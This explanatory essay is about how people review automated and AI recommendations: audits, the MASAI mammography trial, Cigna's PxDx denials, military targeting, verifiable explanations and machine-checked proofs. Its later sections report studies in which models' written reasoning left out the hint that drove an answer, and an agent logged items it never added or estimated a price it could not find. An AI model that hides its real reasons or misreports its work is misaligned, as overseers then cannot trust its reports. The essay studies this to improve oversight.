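Romanchuk and Bondar leave out decisions that are low-stakes or reversible. Reviewers can reasonably spend less time on these, but a mistake is reversible only if somebody notices it and can get it changed. For example, a patient whose insurance claim is wrongly refused may pay the bill rather than appeal.

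### Errors the system is sure about

Suppose a clinic used a certain billing code for cosmetic surgery until last month and now uses it for burns. The insurer's software, which learned from old claims, recommends refusing a burn patient's claim with 99 per cent confidence. Under Chow's rule, the claim never reaches a person. Learning to defer doesn't help, because there were no earlier cases like this to show that people do better on them. Review by stakes helps only if the claim is expensive.

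The insurer won't learn about the problem from its reviewers either, because they see only the claims the software flagged as doubtful. They may catch nearly every error in those claims, which would make the insurer think the arrangement works.

A random audit gives every case the same chance of being checked, regardless of the software's confidence. Suppose the insurer uses 6 of its 60 daily checks on random cases from those the ranking did not select, about 1.1 per cent of which are wrong. At 80 per cent detection, the audit catches one error every 19 working days. Six checks on highly ranked cases might catch one every two days, so audits are an inefficient way to catch errors.

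The audits are worth doing because they measure how many errors escape review. After a year the firm has audited 1,500 cases and found about 13 errors. Allowing for the fifth of errors that audits miss, it estimates that roughly six a day escape review. If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of errors such an audit would reveal is below 3/n. Finding none in 300 cases therefore rules out a rate much above 1 per cent, but not a rate of one in 500.

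Rare errors make small audits unreliable in another way. Jarmak describes 1,000 items of which 20 are defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Oversampling borderline and defective items, then reweighting the results, gives a more stable estimate. But the firm must already know roughly where the defects are. It doesn't know this for confident errors, so part of the audit has to remain purely random.

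### Mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists ordinarily read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes software that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans intended for each score. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10, so the score determined only whether a second radiologist read the scan.

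The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after reading the scan without them. The researchers showed the scores deliberately, to make use of automation bias. They hoped that knowing the risk would make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones.

The early results for about 40,000 women in the AI group show how well the software sorted the scans:

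| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7 per cent of the scans contained 85 per cent of the cancers the radiologists found. That looks far better than the insurer's hypothetical ranking, but the table leaves out any cancers the radiologists missed. The radiologists also knew the scores and gave the highest-scoring group two readings.

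To find the missed cancers, the researchers followed the women for at least two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. This follow-up served as an audit of everyone, including women with low scores.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists made 44.2 per cent fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 against 109,692). They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False positives were about equally common in both groups.

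In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's interval-cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, about 82 and 93 cases. The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20 per cent more interval cancers in return for the saved work, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but does not establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

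Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Higher sensitivity is not always a benefit, because it can come partly from overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have harmed the patient. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or breast-cancer deaths.

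The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a hospital can move human attention from low-risk to high-risk cases without an obvious loss. But it tested the scores, the marks and the reduced reading together, so it is unclear which of them produced the extra detections. The radiologists all worked in one unit, and most were experienced. The trial also did not test leaving low-risk scans to the software alone, which would save much more work.

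Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved, rather than measuring it, by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. That is 72 seconds a scan, the same time the insurer's reviewers had for each recommendation. It may be long enough for a specialist with the whole image on the screen to do a proper check, but probably not for a doctor who must first open a patient's file and read it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim

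In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna. The system used a list that paired tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for them. If a claim didn't match the list, the system sent it to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

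Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even doing nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, this doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

The computer passed the claims that didn't fit its list to a person, which resembles deferral, but that person had neither the time nor the information to add anything. A Cigna doctor denied Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, coverage for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified.

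Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so an insurer that relied on appeals to find its mistakes would hear about very few of them.

The sums involved help explain why nobody wanted a longer review. Former executives said that processing a denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. When a proper check costs more than the claim, an insurer can pay or refuse the claim without one. The insurer bears the cost of mistaken payments, but patients bear the cost of mistaken refusals.

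Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It told InsuranceNewsNet that reviews take place after treatment, so nobody loses care, and that the process speeds up payment and "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). A list of approved pairs is indeed much simpler than a machine-learning system, but the doctors spend the same time on each claim either way.

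Employers can also lower H by setting the pace. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who caught wrong names, body parts and diseases in files that nurses had prepared. Day said her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes and told her to work faster.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims, including those of three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx, but let allegations of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. The judge wrote that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical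 director pushes the button". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

The ruling concerned the plaintiffs' allegations, which had not been proved. When the parties filed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and two named plaintiffs remained. The judge had not yet decided whether they could represent a wider class of patients, and the trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

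### Twenty seconds a target in Gaza

The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, reported on a military system whose errors can do far more harm. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to some of them, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

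A check like that can catch only one kind of error, a woman marked by mistake. It would miss male police officers, male relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name, all of whom the sources said Lavender sometimes marked.

Abraham's sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The army then approved the system's wide use. If the same rate held for all 37,000, around 3,700 people were on the list wrongly. On this account, the audit measured the errors, but the army treated a 10 per cent error rate as grounds for less checking, even though killing is irreversible.

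The Israeli army denied the central claims in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. Both sides therefore agree that some such system exists, but they dispute its role in choosing targets and how much time analysts spent. The figure of 20 seconds comes from the officers' testimony.

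### A thousand targets in a day in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Many people can check targets at the same time, so the rate alone doesn't show that review was superficial. At 12 minutes each, 1,000 checks would take 200 hours, or 25 people working one eight-hour shift each. If a proper check took ten hours, the same list would need 1,250 shifts. Planners may also have prepared and checked many of the targets before the war began. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent and when they did the work.

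One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Why it hit the school has not been established. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Even if a human did make the final decision, that would not show how long the person had or what information was on the screen.

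If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, extra minutes of review might not have saved the school. Nothing in an old record would have lowered the system's confidence in the target, so a confidence threshold would not have flagged it. A reviewer checking the recommendation against the same record would have found no discrepancy. To save the school, someone would have had to look at a recent image of the building or act on the warnings.

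## Explanations that let a reviewer check a recommendation

A reviewer who has 12 minutes and only a recommendation must either work out the case from scratch or trust the software. Many systems therefore display an explanation next to the answer. Some explanations make checking much quicker, but others take time to read without helping the reviewer tell whether the answer is right.

### A path through a maze

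*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose a program reports only that a maze has a way out. The person then has to solve the maze or trust the program. If the program also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The drawn route is a certificate, like a van route offered as proof that a route under 80 kilometres exists.

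A cited passage can also let a reviewer check the answer to a factual question. Suppose a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the sentence in a biography that names the town. A reader who trusts the biography can confirm the answer by reading that sentence.

Highlighted words in a film review can look like evidence for a program's label without letting the reader check it. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, complains that the characters never develop, and concludes that the film was terrible. The program highlights the praise and wrongly labels the review positive. To discover the error, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

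An answer that people can check is worth having even from a poor program. Suppose a person can always tell whether the program's answer is right, accepts it if so, and otherwise works alone. If the program is right with probability a, and the person is right with probability h on the remaining cases, the pair is right with probability

a + (1 − a)h.

Fok and Weld imagine an image-recognition program that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If people can check its answers, someone who scores 80 per cent alone would reach 82 per cent with it, and someone who scores 50 per cent would reach 55. Both are cases of synergy, meaning that the person and the program together do better than either alone. Without a way to check, both people would do best to ignore the program.

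Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people who saw explanations did not outperform the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. People who saw explanations also did so in the remaining five, the only cases in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer.

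The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were known. Some of the sorting required judgement. For example, they counted written arguments about a long text as verifiable when the reader could question the AI, but not when the arguments were fixed. The five successes were a maze task and four kinds of question answering, so none came from a clinic or a court. In a stricter test, independent judges would decide before the experiment which explanations were verifiable.

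Even in a maze, a drawn route proves only some things. A route that crosses a wall doesn't show that no other route exists, and a route to one exit doesn't show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each of the three would show which is nearest. That works if the maze has no loops, because each exit then has only one route. If it has loops, the person must trust that each line is the shortest route to its exit, which is the same problem the van dispatcher has.

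For some decisions there is nothing to draw. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of guidance for software designers, recommends Fok and Weld's approach for mazes and factual questions. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the people who will use the system.

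### When people bother to check

Huang and colleagues' model of delegation assumed that workers weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea on people. They describe it in words, but a simple version fits in one line. A person checks when

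p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is what accepting an error would cost the person, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. If the AI is wrong one time in five and an error costs 50 cents, a check that always finds and fixes the error is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If an error costs one cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent.

Across five studies, 731 crowdworkers tried to work out which of four exits on the edge of a maze was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

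In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw the route highlighted. Highlighting reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. This is what we would expect if overreliance depends on the effort of checking, since solving a small maze takes hardly more effort than following a highlighted route through it.

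Another 170 people received the same routes as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). They accepted about as many wrong answers as people who had no explanation. The directions gave the same information as the highlighted line, but people had to trace them through the maze.

The researchers also tried making errors obvious by turning the AI's line blue wherever it went through a wall, and overreliance fell to 0 per cent. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong AI answers each, so the true rate could still be several per cent. A designer would also struggle to copy this design, because a program that can detect its own illegal move might as well correct it.

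In one of the other two studies, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the last study, 76 people chose between solving a maze for 100 credits without an explanation and solving it for fewer credits with one. They gave up about 19 more credits (just under two cents) for a highlighted route than for written directions.

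These experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort or errors matter more, at least in mazes. They may also explain why earlier studies found no benefit from explanations. An explanation of a text saves no effort if it takes as long to read as the text itself. This might be partly why Vaccaro and colleagues found explanations associated with augmentation but not with synergy.

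However, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people ideal explanations, in which every right answer to a maze came with a valid route and every wrong answer came with a route through a wall. Real software can give a bad reason for a right answer or a plausible reason for a wrong one. The participants also faced no serious consequences, and some enjoyed the mazes.

Fok and Weld also object to judging people by whether they accepted an answer that turned out to be wrong. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time has good reason to accept advice that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, including on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Overreliance rates are useful for comparing two designs, but a high rate does not prove that people were careless.

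### What each kind of explanation can confirm

Some models are simple enough to read in full. Suppose a clinic's formula gives a mole three points if it has changed shape, two if it is wider than 6 millimetres and one if the patient is over 50, and recommends a biopsy at four points. A doctor can redo the sum, notice if the program has the wrong age, and see that the formula ignores family history. The US Food and Drug Administration also considers whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation like this when it decides which software to regulate.

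The doctor cannot tell from the formula whether a change of shape deserves three points or two, because that takes the results of many biopsies. A formula that adds up weighted inputs is simple in form, but no one can check it by hand if it has 10,000 of them. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with models they could read than with opaque models that had explanations added afterwards.

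Feature attributions are the usual explanation for an opaque model. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to the model's answer. A bank's screen might show that a missed payment was the main reason the model refused a loan, and the loan officer might know that the customer never missed one. A program that detects lung cancer might highlight a smudge outside the lung on a scan, which should make a radiologist suspicious.

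An attribution can reveal a wrong input or an absurd reason, but even a perfect account of why the model refused the loan doesn't show whether the customer would have repaid it. Attributions are also approximate. An absurd reason doesn't prove the answer wrong, since the patient with the smudge may still have cancer, so the radiologist has to read the scan from the beginning and saves no time.

Retrieved sources let the reviewer confirm that a document exists, that it contains the quoted passage, and that the passage supports the claim. They don't show that the document is right or that the system looked for others that disagree. This matters little for the capital of Lebanon, which any good encyclopaedia gives, but a great deal for the best treatment of a rare cancer, where the system could cite ten genuine sources and leave out the one trial that found harm.

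Written reasoning can be the most useful explanation or the most misleading. A reader can check the arithmetic, look up the rule and see whether the conclusion follows. If every step holds, it doesn't matter how the program found the answer. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem and work out the proof a week later, and the proof is still valid. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore care less about whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the answer, than about whether it lets the reader verify the answer.

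Faithfulness matters when the reader can't check every step and treats the reasoning as a sign that the program based its recommendation on the right factors. An insurer's program might refuse a claim because of the patient's postcode but give a sensible explanation about medical necessity. A reviewer convinced by this explanation would miss the real reason.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

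Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer should not take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

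In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. This happened on about 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

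The two tests give very different rates for the same Claude model, which makes sense because one counts only cases where a hint changed the answer. Neither rate would apply to a newer model or a hospital's questions. But a reviewer can turn the second test into an easy check by asking the question the other way round and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

A log of a program's actions can also be false. In a 2026 study, an agent ordering a pizza added two items to the basket, garlic puffs and fries, but its log recorded three. The person supervising the agent believed the log, though the browser showed only two added items.

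### Reading an agent's record of its work

That order comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for a person and records its steps in a trace, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

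One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed. The price was a small detail in a long trace, and participants found the traces wordy and repetitive.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge finished answers, some of them wrong.

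| Display | What it showed | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | A short written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so some of the differences in results may be due to easier tasks. People also spent longest on the specification, almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result. An agent can make a mistake in carrying out a sensible plan, and a summary of the plan doesn't show that mistake.

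The researchers then combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new interface (37 of 48 verdicts) and 72.9 per cent with the old one (35 of 48).

The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct verdicts came from right answers that people using the old interface had rejected. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.82 instead of 3.64 on a seven-point scale. They also took less time to identify an error correctly, 230 seconds instead of 271, but with so few people that difference could be chance.

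The green ticks on the checklist may have added to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Unlike an error in the line through the maze, a wrong tick can't be spotted without opening the evidence. Participants tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One said the agent was supposedly "doing this complete search, but I can't really check that".

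The list of assumptions looks more promising, because it helps a reviewer check whether the agent solved the right problem. At the aquarium, where Washington State residents have to tick a box to get the resident price, the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it assumed that the family lived in Washington. A parent would not guess these assumptions from the total, but can correct them in seconds once they are listed.

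Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people per study, so they could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. The increase in misplaced confidence is uncertain too, because its confidence interval barely excludes zero. Even so, a firm that judged the new interface by how confident its staff said they felt would have reached the wrong conclusion.

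### Advice with and without a rationale

The maze and agent studies used tasks with right or wrong answers, but many organisations also want advice on matters of judgement, such as which applicants deserve a closer look. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs. They took 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health challenge and asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners, mostly students, to decide which should advance to the next round.

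OpenAI's GPT-4 judged each entry on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the applicant had at least a prototype, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to justify an outside reviewer's time. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's pass or fail verdicts alone, or with the verdicts and a short written rationale for each. All screeners could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

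Without AI, screeners passed 68 per cent of entries. They passed 62 per cent with the bare verdicts and 57 per cent with the rationales. The added effect of the rationale depended on the type of criterion:

- When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, the bare verdict lowered the pass rate by 22.9 percentage points and the verdict with a rationale lowered it by 19.6. Chance could easily explain the difference.
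- When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of opinion, the bare verdict lowered the pass rate by 20.3 points, from 76 to 56 per cent. Adding a rationale lowered it by 31.8 points, to about 44 per cent.

The rationale therefore made people follow the advice more often only where they had no fact to check it against. Screeners can check whether an application describes a prototype without reading a rationale. No passage in the application can prove that the idea isn't good enough, so on that question the rationale could only persuade them. The experts' decisions shifted about as much as the other screeners'.

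Following the advice more often isn't necessarily a mistake. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, and screeners working without AI were too lenient to do that. In a supplementary analysis, Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with outside judges' ratings. By that measure, screeners who saw only the AI's verdicts selected better entries than those without AI and those who also saw rationales. This is a reason not to assume that rationales improve decisions, although other people's ratings are a weaker standard than ground truth.

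The researchers also tracked mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to pass the entry. They may have found evidence against the advice, or they may have disagreed first and then looked for support. The researchers didn't assign screeners to click more or less, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

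### Teaching the reviewer

The explanations discussed so far are meant to help a reviewer check a single answer. Teaching might instead improve the reviewer's own ability, so they can check more answers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

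AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers the researchers studied. Before it moves, the program explores many continuations and picks one. The researchers compared the chosen continuation with rejected ones and searched for a set of weights v, most of them zero, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers at step t of the chosen and the rejected continuation. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight in v and adding up the results. Such a v corresponds to something AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things the plan avoids. They called each v a concept, though at this stage it was only a list of numbers that might mean nothing.

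To find out which concepts were useful, the researchers tried to teach them to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than two in 100 of the original candidates.

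In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black attacks the bishop with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3, but the pawn move has weakened the black king's defences. Several moves later, that weakness makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen.

The researchers had no reliable way to put such concepts into words, so they taught by example. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first solved puzzles without help. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts.

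All four improved. One went from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four participants and no comparison group that studied other strong but unrelated AlphaZero moves. The lesson may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that anyway. The final puzzles may also have been easier, despite the random split. And it took specialist researchers and world-class pupils to produce about 11 more correct answers.

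In this study, an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters learned to find the moves AlphaZero would play, which could help them understand a surprising recommendation. It is unknown whether this would help them reject a bad one, because they could have picked up the program's blind spots along with its insights. To test this, researchers would have to include positions where AlphaZero's move is a mistake and check whether the grandmasters catch more of these mistakes after the lesson than before.

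## Recommendations that come with a machine-checkable proof

A dispatcher doesn't have to plan routes as well as the routing program does if every route comes with a certificate. *Certifying algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer, 2011) gives a general account of this approach. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer, and a separate program, the checker, confirms that the certificate proves the answer. The checker must be simple enough for people to read its code or prove it correct. The main program can then be very large, badly written or beyond anyone's understanding, because a wrong answer has no valid certificate.

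One of their examples amounts to splitting a group in two. Suppose a hospital wants to divide 40 porters between a day shift and a night shift so that nobody works with a colleague they have fallen out with. If a split exists, the program returns the two lists, and the checker confirms that no quarrelling pair shares a shift. If no split exists, the program returns a ring of, say, five porters, each of whom has fallen out with the next. Shifts would have to alternate around the ring, but with an odd number of people, the last porter ends up on the same shift as the first, and those two have also fallen out. The checker can therefore rule out all 1.1 trillion ways of assigning 40 people to two shifts by confirming those five quarrels.

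If a certificate is faulty, somebody has to review the answer in some other way. The answer may still be good, since the program may have made a mistake only in the proof.

### The best load for a van

Suppose a van has room for four pallets and can chill at most three of them. A chilled pallet earns $300 and a dry one $200. With x chilled pallets and y dry ones, and counting in hundreds of dollars, the firm wants to

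maximise 3x + 2y, where x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The program proposes x = 3 and y = 1, which earns 11, or $1,100. The load fits, because 3 + 1 is 4 and only three pallets need chilling. To prove that no other load earns more, the program adds a certificate consisting of two numbers, 2 and 1. The checker multiplies the limit on space by 2 and the limit on chilling by 1, then adds the results:

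2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which is the same as 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every load that fits in the van obeys both limits, so no load can earn more than $1,100. The checker has therefore ruled out a better load without examining any of the alternatives. If a bug had made the program propose two pallets of each kind, that plan would have earned $1,000, less than the $1,100 bound, and the checker would not have confirmed it as the best.

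The same method works for any linear programme, a planning problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. The certificate has one multiplier for each limit, none of them negative. The checker multiplies each limit by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the left-hand side of the total is at least as large as the goal for every permitted plan. The right-hand side is then an upper bound on the goal. The strong duality theorem guarantees that if a linear programme has a best answer, some set of multipliers gives a bound exactly equal to it. For a plan with 10,000 quantities and 5,000 limits, the checker goes once through a table of at most 50 million numbers, which is little work for a computer.

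A proof needs extra steps when the answer must be a whole number. If a van is 7 metres long and each pallet takes up 2 metres, the multipliers show only that it can carry at most 3.5 pallets. The checker also needs the step that a whole number no greater than 3.5 is no greater than 3. Proofs that a delivery route is the shortest use a great many such steps, which is why they can take so long to find. An unfinished proof is still useful. If the best plan found earns $1,100 and the proof so far shows that no plan can earn more than $1,150, the firm knows it is giving up at most $50 and can decide whether to keep the computer running.

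### How Lean checks a proof

Multipliers suit planning problems, but a theorem may need any kind of argument. Lean, the program that checked the Navier–Stokes proof, can in principle check all of them. A Lean file contains a statement, such as "there are infinitely many primes", and code that is meant to prove it. The code may call on arbitrarily elaborate search procedures, but their output must reduce to elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then does the same job as the checker for the van, testing each step against a fixed set of logical rules. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean's designers isolated the kernel and kept it small to make the whole system more trustworthy.

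An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by typing "sorry", or add an axiom, which is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Both show up when a reviewer prints the axioms that a theorem depends on. The list should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Reviewers have particular reason to run this check on machine-written proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain accidents, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

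Until recently, machine-checkable proofs took too much work for most people to produce. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took some 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Proofs like these draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems to which more than 700 people have contributed.

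### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he made public on 20 November 2026. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. He announced that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

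Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any machine-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement match the intended one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers worked through all four within about a day.

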